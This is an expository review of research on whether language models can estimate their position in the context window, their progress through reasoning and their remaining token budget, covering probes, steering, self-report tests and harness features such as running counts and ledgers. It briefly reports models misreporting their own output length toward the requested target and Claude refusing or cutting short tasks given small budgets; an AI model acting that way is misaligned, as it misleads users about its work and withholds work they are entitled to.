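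The model computes its position in a line, the line's limit and the difference between them, and acts on the result. Remaining context is made up of the same three quantities, but the line-break count does not extend to the context window. It restarts at every line break and reaches about 300 characters at most in these experiments, whereas a coding agent may be 150,000 tokens into its window. Earlier lines also show how wide a line can be, while nothing comparable in an ordinary prompt shows where the window ends. Wrapped text is common in training data, and a model that loses count predicts line endings less well, but the next word in a document rarely depends on whether it is the 100,000th or the 110,000th. The count affects whether the model writes a line break, but neither group tested whether the model could say how many characters it had written.

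### Progress through a stretch of thinking

Reasoning models write out a long stretch of thinking before their answer, and a separate group of studies uses probes to estimate how far through it they are. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, studied two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one built on Qwen with 32 billion parameters and one on Llama with 8 billion. For each of two sets of mathematics problems, they took 30 problems and had each model solve them five times. They labelled the j-th token of a thinking stretch with its progress,

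p = j/N,

where N is the number of tokens in the finished stretch. They then trained a linear probe to predict p from the last layer's activations. The probe did as well on new problems as a small neural network, and its predictions rose fairly steadily as the model worked. They often dropped when the model began to check its solution by another method.

Unlike position, progress depends on N, but the two are easy to confuse. If most thinking stretches are about 4,000 tokens long, a probe that reads the position and divides by 4,000 will predict progress well without any information about how work on the problem is going.

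In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divided thinking stretches into tenths and trained linear probes to predict which tenth a token came from. They trained the probes only on stretches of up to about 16,000 tokens but tested them on longer ones too. The figures below are for a layer in the middle of each network, and random guesses would score 10 per cent.

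| Model | Correct tenth, up to 16,000 tokens | Correct tenth, longer stretches |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 21.2% |

DeepScaleR's results nearly collapsed on longer stretches, as one would expect if the probe had mostly learned position and typical length. The Qwen results held up better, but simply dividing the current length by the average final length also works fairly well. On competition problems with stretches under 16,000 tokens, this method had an error of 23.7 percentage points, compared with 19.2 for the best Qwen3-0.6B probe. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues therefore treat their probes as weak evidence that the models track the progress of their reasoning.

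Some information about the state of the reasoning seems to be separate from position. *ROM* (2026) describes a probe that detects when thinking turns redundant. The paper compares the last 20 useful tokens with the first 20 redundant ones in 61 responses by Qwen3-8B. The probe classified 85.9 per cent of the tokens correctly, while a classifier given only their positions did no better than chance. Controlling for position left the two kinds of token about as easy to separate. A model could therefore represent that it already has its answer without representing how many tokens it took to get there.

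### Steering the length of thinking

Eisenstadt and colleagues tested for use by adding a multiple of the probe's weight vector θ to the activations:

h′ = h + αθ.

This raises the probe's estimate of progress by α‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. If the model relies on the same estimate, it should behave as though it were further along and finish sooner. Thinking did become shorter as α rose. In the Llama-based model, with a prompt that asked for brevity, thinking on grade-school problems fell from an average of about 500 tokens to under 350.

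The effect of steering on accuracy depended on the token cap. With a cap of 512 tokens on harder problems, the Qwen-based model gave 36 correct answers without steering and 100 with strong steering, mainly because it reached an answer before the cap more often. With a cap of 2,048, its correct answers rose only from 278 to 284, while its wrong answers rose from 2 to 12. The Llama-based model's correct answers fell from 112 to 102 with the 2,048-token cap.

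Eisenstadt and colleagues infer that the vector is an active control signal in the model's computation. A simpler explanation is available, because they add the vector at the last layer, after all attention. The only remaining step multiplies h by an output matrix U to give each token in the vocabulary a score. Ignoring any normalisation in between, steering changes those scores from Uh to

Uh + αUθ.

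The added term αUθ is the same at every step, so it raises the scores of some tokens and lowers the scores of others by fixed amounts, whatever the model has computed about its progress. If θ favours words that usually occur late in a solution, such as those that introduce a final answer, it will shorten the thinking without changing any internal estimate. The main experiments don't compare θ with a random direction of the same size. Intervening at an earlier layer would be more informative, because the rest of the network could still act on the altered estimate.

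Researchers can also change the length of thinking with vectors unrelated to progress. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) reports a vector built from a single example with a long and a short version of the reasoning. Depending on its sign, the vector lengthened or shortened the thinking of a 7-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek family. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* describes a vector that controls the switch between slow and fast thinking. A shorter answer after steering is therefore weak evidence that the model used an estimate of its progress.

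### From progress to expected length

An estimate of progress also gives an estimate of length. If a model is k tokens into its thinking and has completed a fraction p of it, the total will be k/p tokens and the remainder k(1 − p)/p. For example, if a model is 40 per cent done at 4,000 tokens, the total will be 10,000 tokens and the remainder 6,000.

Converting estimated progress into remaining tokens magnifies errors. If an estimate of 40 per cent may be off by 16 percentage points in either direction, true progress could be as low as 24 per cent or as high as 56 per cent. The rest of the job could therefore need about 12,700 tokens, a quarter of a 50,000-token allowance, or only about 3,100, a sixteenth of it. Errors matter most near the beginning, when it is most useful for an agent to know whether a job will fit.

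Part of the error may be unavoidable, because the model samples its words at random and could finish the same partial solution at different lengths. To measure this variation, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues had each model complete 3,000 partial solutions eight times each, and calculated the progress that each completion implied. These values differed from their average by 2.7 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 5.9 for DeepScaleR and 6.5 for Qwen3-0.6B. At least on these mathematics problems, the length of a solution is therefore fairly predictable in principle from the point it has reached, and the probes are much less accurate than this variation would allow.

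### Decoded progress and stated progress

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also trained the models to state their progress. They inserted the correct percentage after each segment of existing solutions and fine-tuned the models on the result. In some runs, they hid some of the earlier percentages during training so that a model could not simply continue the sequence.

The best version of Qwen3-4B, trained with hidden percentages, was off by an average of 16.1 percentage points in mathematics. Always answering "50 per cent" would give an error of about 25 points if the reports were evenly spaced. In a smaller test, the model's error was 16.7 points when the researchers removed its earlier reports and 17.5 when it could see them, so it wasn't just extrapolating from them. On a set of logic puzzles and other non-mathematical tasks, its error was similar, at 15.7 points, but estimates based only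 on token position and typical length often did better than the trained models.

On 40 solutions longer than about 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B fine-tuned without the hiding procedure stated its progress with an average error of 37.8 points. A probe on the original model's activations, at the same places in the same texts, had an average error of 13.7 points. This suggests that the original network contained information about progress that the fine-tuned model's statements did not reflect. The evidence is limited, because the researchers tried six probes on a small sample and fine-tuning may have altered the activations. On shorter solutions, the version trained with hidden percentages was more accurate than any of the probes.

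Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues did not try shifting the decoded progress inside the network to see whether the stated percentage shifted too, as it should if the percentage came from that progress. The experiments on position in the context window are further from establishing such a link, because Haviv and colleagues decoded position and Wang estimated it, but neither asked the models where they were. Gurnee and colleagues changed a count and the output changed with it, but the count covered a single line and the output was a line break.

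## What models answer when asked how long their context is

A direct way to test whether a model can report its position is to ask it. Researchers first asked models for the length of short texts in words, and by 2026 were asking for the length of whole contexts in tokens.

### Counting words

Tan, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested seven models in *Can I understand what I create?* They asked each model for a paragraph with an exact number of words, from 50 to 149. In a separate conversation, they showed the model its paragraph and asked how many words it contained. GPT-4's answer matched the requested number for 3 of 100 paragraphs, and no other model's answer matched for more than one. Tan and colleagues had expected better results, because models process text one token at a time.

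The test compared the model's answer with the requested number of words, so a model that wrote 60 words instead of 56 and correctly counted 60 would fail. In a second version, the model wrote another paragraph with as many words as the first, and the score was the share of cases in which its counts for the two paragraphs agreed. This version could reward wrong counts, since a model that answered "100" every time would get full marks. Llama 3 8B scored 66 per cent on the second version and zero on the first.

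*LIFEBench* (2025) asked models to write a response of a requested length and then report its actual word count, not the target. For most models, the reported count was closer to the target than the real count was. A model that wrote 1,200 words when asked for 2,000 might, for example, report 1,800. These models apparently relied on the number they could see in the prompt rather than on how much they had written. o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported their counts more accurately, and models with accurate reports also tended to keep closer to the requested length.

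*TASE* has separate tasks for exact and relative length. In the exact-length task, a model either counts the words in a text of 5 to 254 words or writes a text of a given length. In the sorting task, it puts three texts in order of length, with gaps of about 10 per cent between them. Random ordering would be right one time in six. (The Chinese and Korean versions of both tasks use characters instead of words.)

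| | Exact length | Sorting by length |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98.2% | 96.1% |
| o3 | 93.7% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 77.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.3% | 24.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted texts by length correctly twice as often as it gave their exact lengths. Sorting requires less precision, since a model can be 4 per cent off on each text and still get the order right. Even so, the gap suggests that a model may judge relative length fairly well when it can't give the exact number.

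Thinking before answering helps. Instructions to reason step by step raised o1-mini's average on the five *TASE* tasks that involve whole words from 23 to 37 per cent. While thinking, a model can number the words of a short text one by one, but this doesn't work for a long context, because listing 100,000 tokens would add at least another 100,000. Training on similar synthetic examples also raised the exact-length score of Qwen2.5-14B from 4.9 to 27.2 per cent, so low scores partly reflect a skill the model had never learned.

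Some newer tests ask for token counts instead of word counts. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) gives models their own summaries of government reports and asks for the length in tokens. A prompt in *Lost in Context* (2026) asks for the number of tokens in a solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Both concern the length of a block of text, not the model's position in the context window. In *BAGEN* (2026), the prompt lists how many tokens each earlier turn used, and the model forecasts a range for the tokens that the job still needs.

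### Estimating the size of an agent's transcript

Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, asked about the whole context. They had built VISTA, a harness that divides an agent's context into blocks and adds a ledger with the size and age of each block and the remaining budget. The agent can use the ledger to decide which bulky blocks to move into storage. To find out whether models need it, Xu and colleagues tested how well they estimate sizes without it:

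1. They took transcripts of agents at work on LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 tool-using tasks in which the researcher controls how fast the context grows. In 29 runs, the agent had moved something into storage, and they kept the transcript up to the first such moment.
2. They dropped blocks from the end of any transcript longer than 100,000 tokens until it fitted.
3. They removed everything that might reveal a count, such as the instructions for managing context and the notices about the token limit. A search for leftover mentions of tokens, budgets or usage found none.
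4. In separate requests, they asked four models for the size of the whole transcript, for the sizes of four sampled blocks, and for the larger block in each of several pairs. They reported the results for close pairs, in which the larger block was at most twice the size of the smaller.

They scored the size estimates by relative error, |estimate − true size| / true size, and took the median.

| Model | Error, whole transcript | Error, single block | Close pairs correct | Close pairs correct, with ledger |
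|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 67% | 83% |
| GLM-5 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 73% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.44 | 0.28 | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.24 | 68% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's median relative error was 0.84, so half of its estimates were at least that far off. For a transcript of 100,000 tokens, an error of 0.84 means an estimate of either 16,000 or 184,000. The lower figure is close to the worst possible underestimate, since an underestimate's relative error cannot exceed 1. The main LOCA-Bench runs had a budget of 128,000 tokens, which would leave 28,000. An agent that relied on the lower estimate would expect to have 112,000 tokens left, four times the true number. An agent that relied on the higher one would calculate that it had already exceeded the budget by 56,000.

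The model's estimates for single blocks were much better than its estimate for the whole transcript. If it had judged every block 37 per cent too small and added up the results, its total would also have been 37 per cent too low. Either it misjudged the largest blocks, which contribute most to the total, more badly than the sampled ones, or it didn't get its figure for the whole transcript by adding up the blocks.

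Xu and colleagues call models "proprioceptively blind" to their own context, which is too strong as far as single blocks are concerned. Guessing would get half of the close pairs right, and the models got between 67 and 75 per cent. In the theoretical part of the paper, Xu and colleagues represent a model's impression of a block's size, w, as

w = ln s + ε,

where s is the true size and ε is random error with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of σ. They offer this for analysis and did not fit it to their data, but a rough check is possible. If one block is 1.5 times the size of the other, the chance of picking the larger one is

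Φ(ln 1.5 / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracies of 67 and 75 per cent correspond to a σ of about 0.65 and 0.43. Typical estimates of a single block would then be off by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.6, that is, 25 to 36 per cent too low or 33 to 55 per cent too high. The measured errors of 24 to 37 per cent are in the same region, so one noisy impression of size could explain both sets of answers. Where the impression comes from is another matter. Visible features such as the number of rows in a table would be enough.

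Xu and colleagues report that the estimates of total size were "essentially uncorrelated with truth", meaning that larger contexts did not tend to get larger estimates. But with only 29 transcripts, even a correlation of 0.35 would not differ reliably from zero. The transcripts may also be similar in size, since an agent has most reason to move blocks into storage when its context is filling up, and none exceeds 100,000 tokens. If they were all between 80,000 and 100,000 tokens, a model that could easily tell 10,000 tokens from 100,000 might still show no correlation.

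When Xu and colleagues put the ledger at the start of the context, the median error on total size fell to zero for all four models, and the error on single blocks fell to at most 0.02. The ledger also helped agents complete more tasks, but the accurate estimates show only that the models can read sizes from the ledger. Even with both sizes printed there, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the wrong block in about one close pair in six, and GLM-5 in one in eight.

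### Recurring answers and the effect of a hint

In a simpler test, Shao and colleagues gave three models the same 50 inputs of varying length and asked for the number of tokens in the current context. They compared each answer with the prompt length that the model's provider reported, so the prompt was measured in that model's own tokens.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to underestimate the length. If its predecessor did too, the error of 0.84 in the other test more likely reflects an estimate of 16,000 tokens than one of 184,000. GPT-5.4 came closest to the true lengths. The same paper uses Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in other experiments, so these results do not cover the strongest models of the time.

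For longer inputs, the models repeatedly gave a few precise-looking values, such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400 tokens. Ordinary rounding doesn't explain this, because rounding coarse enough to give inputs of different lengths the same figure wouldn't distinguish 9,800 from 10,400. The repetition fits the conjecture that the models reproduce token counts from their training data, and would be unexpected if they converted a smoothly changing internal signal into a number. It doesn't rule out such a signal, though, because a coarse internal estimate of length might determine which of the familiar figures a model gives.

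Shao and colleagues then inserted a token count at a point 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the way through each input. These hints improved the estimates, and later hints helped more. A model with no better sense of length would show the same pattern. Suppose an input is N tokens long and the hint comes after a fraction a of it. The model can read aN and has to estimate only the remaining (1 − a)N. If its estimates are always too low by a fraction e, its error with the hint is

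e(1 − a)N,

which shrinks as the hint moves towards the end. The model could also just copy the hint, with an error of (1 − a)N. For an input of 10,000 tokens and estimates that are 40 per cent too low, the errors would be:

| Position of the hint | Model copies the hint | Model adds an estimate of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | – | 4,000 |
| 25% | 7,500 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 75% | 2,500 | 1,000 |

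A model that only copied the last hint would still do better than it did without one. To test whether a model also accounts for the text since the hint, an experimenter could keep the hint in place and vary the amount of text after it. If the model accounts for that text, its answers should rise by about the number of tokens added. This matters in practice because agents often work with counts that are somewhat out of date.

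### What a wrong estimate can mean

Some of the measured error may arise because different tokenizers count the same text differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows that the amount of text per token also depends on the kind of text. Xu and colleagues used their harness's tokenizer to measure the true sizes for models from four companies. If a transcript is 74,000 tokens long by the harness's count but 100,000 by the model's own, a model that correctly answers 100,000 has a relative error of 0.35. The near-perfect results with the ledger don't rule this out, because the ledger's figures came from the harness too.

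A tokenizer mismatch like this could explain much of an error of 0.43. It can't explain an estimate of 16,000 for a 100,000-token transcript, since tokenizers don't differ by a factor of six on ordinary text. It should also affect blocks and whole transcripts about equally, but all four models did worse on whole transcripts. Shao and colleagues avoided the problem in their test and still found poor estimates for long inputs, so the models have a real weakness in addition to any mismatch.

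That weakness may come from difficulty putting a length into numbers. A model could have a usable internal signal that grows with its position but little practice at converting it into a token count. Gemini 2.5 Pro, similarly, could sort texts whose exact length it got wrong. Probes have found information about length that models don't state. In *How Much is Left?*, a linear probe on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted how many tokens were left in the answer. On texts in ordinary language, its error was 57 to 88 per cent of a statistical baseline's. When a model wrote "Wait", a sign that it was about to revise its reasoning, the prediction rose by more than 70 tokens on average. In Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues' small test on long solutions, a probe also tracked a model's progress more accurately than the model's own statements did.

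Those studies concern the length of an answer and the progress of a solution, and neither compares a model's stated position in the context window with a probe of its position. Until someone makes that comparison on the same inputs, poor estimates could mean either that the model lacks the information or that it can't express it. The comparisons between blocks help a little because they require no numbers. The models were mediocre at these as well as at estimates, so at least part of the problem arises before the conversion into numbers.

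An accurate estimate would also be ambiguous, because the longer contexts in both tests looked longer. GPT-5.4 may have done best because it represents its position well, or because it is better at estimating how many tokens a page of text contains.

Neither test asked how much of the window was left, and Xu and colleagues deliberately removed mentions of the limit, so the results concern only position. Even if an agent knew the limit, its estimate of the remaining context would be off by as many tokens as its estimate of its position. For example, an agent at 100,000 tokens in a 128,000-token window that underestimates its position by 10 per cent would calculate that 38,000 tokens remain instead of 28,000, which is 36 per cent too high.

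### Better judgements after reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to manage its own context during search tasks. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each task several times and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely. During training, the model completed more tasks and got better at answering questions about the state of its context without seeing a ledger. When it could see the ledger, it answered them well from the start. They didn't reward accuracy on these questions, because an improvement would then have shown only that training can teach the answers.

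The result suggests that these networks can do better than the estimates of untrained models. It is weaker evidence that they can track their position. Xu and colleagues describe the improvement as a better ability to recognise when the context needs management, and a model can often recognise this without knowing how long the context is. For example, a long list of search results that no longer matter is worth moving into storage whether the agent is 5,000 or 50,000 tokens in.

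Training also gave the model reasons to learn what a nearly full context looks like. An agent that overruns its budget loses evidence or fails, so success alone favours agents that act in time. In the most successful version of the training, the reward also included a penalty for a crowded context,

max(0, (p/B − 0.8) / 0.2),

where p is the number of tokens in the context and B the budget. The penalty is zero up to 80 per cent of the budget, 0.5 at 90 per cent and 1 when the budget is used up. If the budget stays the same throughout training, a model can avoid the penalty by learning that the context is almost full after, say, eight searches. It would then give better answers about its context on similar tasks without any improvement in how it represents or reports position.

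Better task results and better self-assessment could also have a common cause, such as a general improvement in following instructions. A useful control would be to train the same model for just as long on tasks where the context never fills up. If its answers about its context improved just as much, learning to manage context would not explain the improvement.

Most of the improvement in task success depended on practising the kind of task in the test. After training on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of search questions, the model answered 31.3 per cent of new questions from the same set, compared with 20.0 per cent for the untrained model with the same ledger and tools. After training on GAIA, a collection of general-assistant tasks, it answered only 21.3 per cent of the BrowseComp-Plus questions. If the model's improved judgements about context are equally specific, they probably rely on cues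 learned from the training tasks, and they should get worse when the same number of tokens comes in an unfamiliar form.

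## What changes when the model is told how many tokens it has used

A harness can print a token count in the context so that the model does not have to estimate its position. The model still has to read the count, update it as more tokens are added, and use it to plan, but none of this requires access to positional information.

### Anthropic's running count

Some Claude models have a feature called "context awareness", which gives them the token limit at the start of the conversation and a count of the tokens used and remaining after each tool call. In Anthropic's June 2026 example, the limit is 1,000,000 tokens, and an update reports 35,000 used and 965,000 remaining. In a conversation without tool calls, the model is given the size of the window but not how much of it is full.

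Between updates, the model has to estimate. If the last update reported u tokens used of a limit L, and the context has grown by g tokens since, the remaining context is

L − u − g,

and only g is missing. Early in a large window, g hardly matters. A model that writes 12,000 tokens after the update in this example and ignores them will overstate the remaining context by about 1 per cent. Near the end of a 200,000-token window, the same neglect is serious. If the last update gave 10,000 tokens remaining and the model has since written 6,000, it has 4,000 left and takes itself to have two and a half times as many. A long document pasted in by the user also goes uncounted until the next tool call.

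Earlier updates can help with the estimate. If the count rose by 6,000 tokens over a test log and a short edit, the model can infer how many tokens similar text will use. This would be cue-based inference with better calibration, and it would work with any tokenizer.

The list of models with the feature has changed several times. The newest edition of the documentation dates from 9 November 2026 or later, because it mentions Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* date to that day.

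| Edition | Models with context awareness | Stated budget |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 200,000, 500,000 or 1,000,000 |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 1,000,000 or 200,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 1,000,000 or 200,000 |
| November 2026 or later | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 200,000 |

In the newest edition of its documentation, Anthropic states that no other model receives the token count. It has also deprecated Sonnet 4.5 on its own platform. Anthropic doesn't explain why the list of models is shorter, and it may have changed the API or corrected the documentation.

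For the two remaining models, the API strips thinking from earlier turns, so the context can shrink when the user sends a new message. The last update may then overstate how much of the window is in use until the next tool call.

Anthropic has made strong claims for the feature but published little evidence for them. According to its *Understanding the context window* (October 2025 edition), the models are trained to use the count to keep working "until the very end", and a model without it is like a contestant in a cooking show without a clock. Elsewhere, Anthropic says the updates help prevent Claude from abandoning tasks too early. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, which announced the feature, reports improvements of 39 and 29 per cent on an internal test of search agents. Neither figure isolates the effect of the count, because the first came from combining a file-based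 memory tool with the automatic clearing of old tool results, and the second from the clearing alone.

### A countdown for one job

For most of its newer models, Anthropic instead offers task budgets, which cover a single job. The countdown changes as the model writes and as it processes tool results, so the model has much less to estimate than it would with an update after each tool call. According to the newest documentation, Claude Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 have neither context awareness nor task budgets.

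The countdown shows how much of a token budget is left, not how much context remains. A new user message is supposed to start a fresh budget, but Anthropic acknowledges that the countdown currently also subtracts earlier turns that are still in the context. With a budget of 64,000 tokens and 40,000 tokens of old conversation, the model would start the new task with a countdown near 24,000.

A developer can also make the countdown wrong by accident. An optional setting lets the client state how much of the budget remains, for use when it has deleted or summarised earlier messages. If the client lowers this figure but still sends the whole history, the server subtracts the old messages a second time. Under these rules, the 100,000-token job from Anthropic's guide would go as follows:

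| After request | Tokens really spent | Correct countdown | Countdown with double subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 11,800 | 88,200 | 83,200 |
| 3 | 19,000 | 81,000 | 69,200 |

Over a long job with many requests, the faulty countdown would approach zero when about half the budget was still unspent. Anthropic warned in its June 2026 edition that Claude then wraps up earlier than the real budget requires. Every token spent on the job is still in the context, so a model that compared the countdown with its own position could in principle notice the discrepancy. The warning suggests that Claude paces itself by the countdown instead. But Anthropic gave no measurements with the warning, and a model might follow its harness's figure even if its own estimate conflicted with it.

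The same edition includes a warning about budgets that are correct but too small. Given 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming, Claude may refuse the task, drastically reduce its scope or stop with a partial result. This is a kind of planning, because the model has to compare the budget with a forecast of the work. Claude can also exceed its budget when stopping mid-action would do more harm than finishing.

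### What Claude Code and other harnesses pass on

Claude Code shows the user a percentage but doesn't pass it on to the model, according to really claude code, the maker of the unofficial add-on. Xu and colleagues also list Claude Code as having no context dashboard for the agent, but they mean a detailed map of the context, and a harness without one could still pass on a total. Task budgets aren't available in Claude Code either. Whether a session includes a running count may depend on the model, because the API adds the count to every request for a model with context awareness. A Claude Code session with Haiku 4.5 should therefore include it, while one with a recent Opus model apparently doesn't unless the user installs an add-on.

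The add-on copies the percentage from the user's display into the text that the model reads. It also calculates the average share of the context that a tool call uses and estimates how many more calls will fit. In its example, 32 per cent of the context is full and each call uses 0.38 per cent, so about 68/0.38 = 179 calls remain. Reading one large file can make this estimate wrong. The percentage is relative to the point where Claude Code compacts the context automatically. If that point were 160,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window, "50 per cent used" would mean 80,000 tokens, and a model that took it to mean half the window would overestimate the tokens used by 20,000.

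Harnesses often don't pass the token count to the model because they can act on it without the model's help. The automatic compaction in OpenAI's Codex, for example, works whether or not the model is given the count. Xu and colleagues describe several research systems in which the software layer tracks the size and age of text and hides or moves it by rule. In others, the agent compresses its own context without a list of how many tokens each part uses. Xu and colleagues credit one recent method, ContextBudget, with making token pressure explicit to the agent, but it doesn't give sizes for individual blocks either.

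### Counting tool calls instead of tokens

The clearest comparison of agents with and without a simple counter uses tool calls instead of tokens. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let each web-search agent make up to 100 searches and open up to 100 pages. They budgeted tool calls because calls limit how much an agent can find out and a suitable token budget is hard to set in advance. Their Budget Tracker starts with brief advice on how to behave at different budget levels. After every tool response, it adds the number of calls used and remaining for each tool, with a reminder to make the best use of them.

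Without the tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro left most of a large budget unused. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent searching, increasing the limit from 30 to 100 calls per tool raised the average number of searches only from 13.8 to 14.2. The agent stopped before its context window was full because it had settled on an answer or was stuck.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp | Calls allowed per tool | Correct | Searches made | Cost per question |
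|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |
| Tracker | 100 | 14.6% | – | – |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 calls matched the plain agent with a limit of 100, at 31 per cent lower cost. But when both agents had a limit of 10, the tracker raised the cost by 31 per cent, because the agent used more of its allowance, searching slightly more and opening nearly twice as many pages.

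The tracker improved accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Scores varied by up to 2.3 points between runs, so the consistent improvement is more convincing than any single gain. These comparisons also don't separate the effect of the counter from that of the advice that came with it. An experimenter could test this by keeping the advice and removing the numbers, or by giving false numbers.

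Liu and colleagues then built a larger system, BATS, that plans and checks its work according to the remaining budget. It keeps a branching checklist of tasks. When the agent proposes an answer, a checking step decides whether to accept it, dig further or switch to another line of search. With 100 calls per tool, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's BrowseComp score from 12.6 to 24.6 per cent. Comparing the versions suggests where the 12 points came from:

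- The tracker alone raised the score from 12.6 to 14.6 per cent.
- Adding planning and checking raised it to 18.7 per cent.
- Starting new attempts with the leftover budget, and having a model choose the best answer, raised it to 24.6 per cent.

Ten of the 12 points thus came from procedures that told the agent what to do with its budget.

### A ledger of the whole context

VISTA, Xu and colleagues' harness, gives the agent a ledger that shows the remaining budget and lists each block of context with its identifier, type, group, size and age, and whether it is visible, fixed in place or archived. The harness updates the ledger after every tool result. The agent can archive a block, which leaves a short summary and a file path in its place, and can recover the exact text later by reading the file. If the context exceeds the budget, the harness disables the ordinary tools until the agent has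 made room. The ledger takes little space, with a typical size that peaked at about 340 tokens in a check on one benchmark.

To test the ledger, Xu and colleagues removed it but left the archive and recovery tools in place. With Gemini 3 Flash and a budget of 128,000 tokens, the agent solved 28 of 75 LOCA-Bench tasks without the ledger and 38 with it. They ran the same comparison on two other benchmarks, using DeepSeek V4 Pro. They also tested a version in which a fixed rule determined what to archive.

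| | LOCA-Bench | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with ledger | 50.7% | 58.0% | 73.3% |
| Solved without ledger | 37.3% | 50.0% | 68.5% |
| Solved with fixed archiving rule | 44.0% | 45.3% | 63.6% |
| Tokens per task with ledger | 2.86 million | 135,000 | 33,000 |
| Tokens per task without ledger | 5.25 million | 423,000 | 24,000 |

The gap of ten LOCA-Bench tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because each version attempted each task only once. If the two versions were equally good and their results independent, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten. The other benchmarks show a difference in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Two variants that changed only the wording or layout of the interface scored within a point or two of the full system, so the exact phrasing probably doesn't matter much.

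Over the 75 tasks, the agent without the ledger made 255 archives and 57 recoveries, compared with 69 and 105 for the full system. An agent that doesn't know how much room it has may archive out of caution, then forget or fail to retrieve what it archived. The agent without the ledger did worse than the fixed rule on LOCA-Bench but better on the other two benchmarks.

The experiment doesn't show how much a token count alone would have helped, because removing the ledger took away the sizes, ages and statuses of blocks as well as the remaining budget. Archiving can't directly account for the whole gain, since the agent with the ledger archived something in only 29 of its 75 runs.

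### Choosing which block to remove

Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem about why block sizes matter. Suppose a context is 20,000 tokens over budget and contains 40 blocks. One is a 20,000-token log that the agent will never need again. The other 39 are 5,000 tokens each, and the agent will need all of them. It can make room by archiving either the log or any four of the small blocks.

With a ledger, the agent archives the log and has nothing to recover. If it has no idea of the sizes, it archives blocks at random until it is back within budget. The chance that the log is among its first four choices is one in ten, and on average it puts away 3.75 blocks that it will later have to fetch. Partial information reduces the waste. One bit of information halves the number of candidates:

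| What the agent knows | Information | Needed blocks archived, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the sizes | 0 bits | 3.75 |
| Which 20 blocks include the log | 1 bit | 3.5 |
| Which 10 blocks include the log | 2 bits | 3 |
| Which 5 blocks include the log | 3 bits | 2 |
| Which block is the log | 5.3 bits | 0 |

The theorem sets a minimum for this waste. If there are n blocks, the large one is κ times the size of the others and the agent has I bits of information about which it is, then the average number of needed blocks archived is at least

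κ(1 − (I + 1)/ν), where ν = log₂((n − κ)/κ),

or zero if this is negative. In the example, n is 40 and κ is 4, so an agent with no information must archive at least 2.7 needed blocks on average, however clever its strategy.

Even without a ledger, a model has a noisy estimate of each block's size. Xu and colleagues prove that these estimates carry a limited amount of information, however many blocks there are. The limit is too high to matter in this example, because it is between 6.6 and 15 bits, given the noise implied by the models' comparisons of block sizes, and identifying the log takes only 5.3 bits. An agent that archived the block that looked largest would pick the log between 50 and 83 per cent of the time.

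The theorem therefore doesn't explain the 255 archives by itself. It matters most when there are many more blocks, or when the one to remove is only slightly larger than the rest. It also assumes that the agent finds out after each removal whether it is still over budget. The LOCA-Bench agent may have archived too much simply because it wasn't told its remaining budget and so couldn't tell when to start or when it had archived enough.

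The drop in recoveries only partly fits the theorem. An agent that archives more of the blocks it needs should have to recover more of them to finish its tasks. Since it recovered fewer, it seems to have often continued without text it needed, which is consistent with the theorem but doesn't follow from it.

### Reading the number without using it

Reading the ledger accurately doesn't guarantee that a model will plan well. DeepSeek V4 Pro read it almost perfectly, yet it and GLM-5 gained less from VISTA on LOCA-Bench than the other two models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more despite reading the ledger less accurately. Xu and colleagues suggest that a ledger helps little if a model lacks the skill to manage its context. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on four models that also differed in other ways.

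Liu and colleagues found that agents can stop even after being told about their remaining budget. Each time an agent proposed an answer, they told it that it still had tool calls left and should look at more sources. These reminders raised the plain agent's accuracy at first, but the gains levelled off. The runs ended when the agent had declined to use any tool five times in a row. With the Budget Tracker, accuracy kept improving past the point where the plain agent had levelled off. A continuous count was evidently more useful than a reminder at the end, perhaps because it came while the agent could still change its plan.

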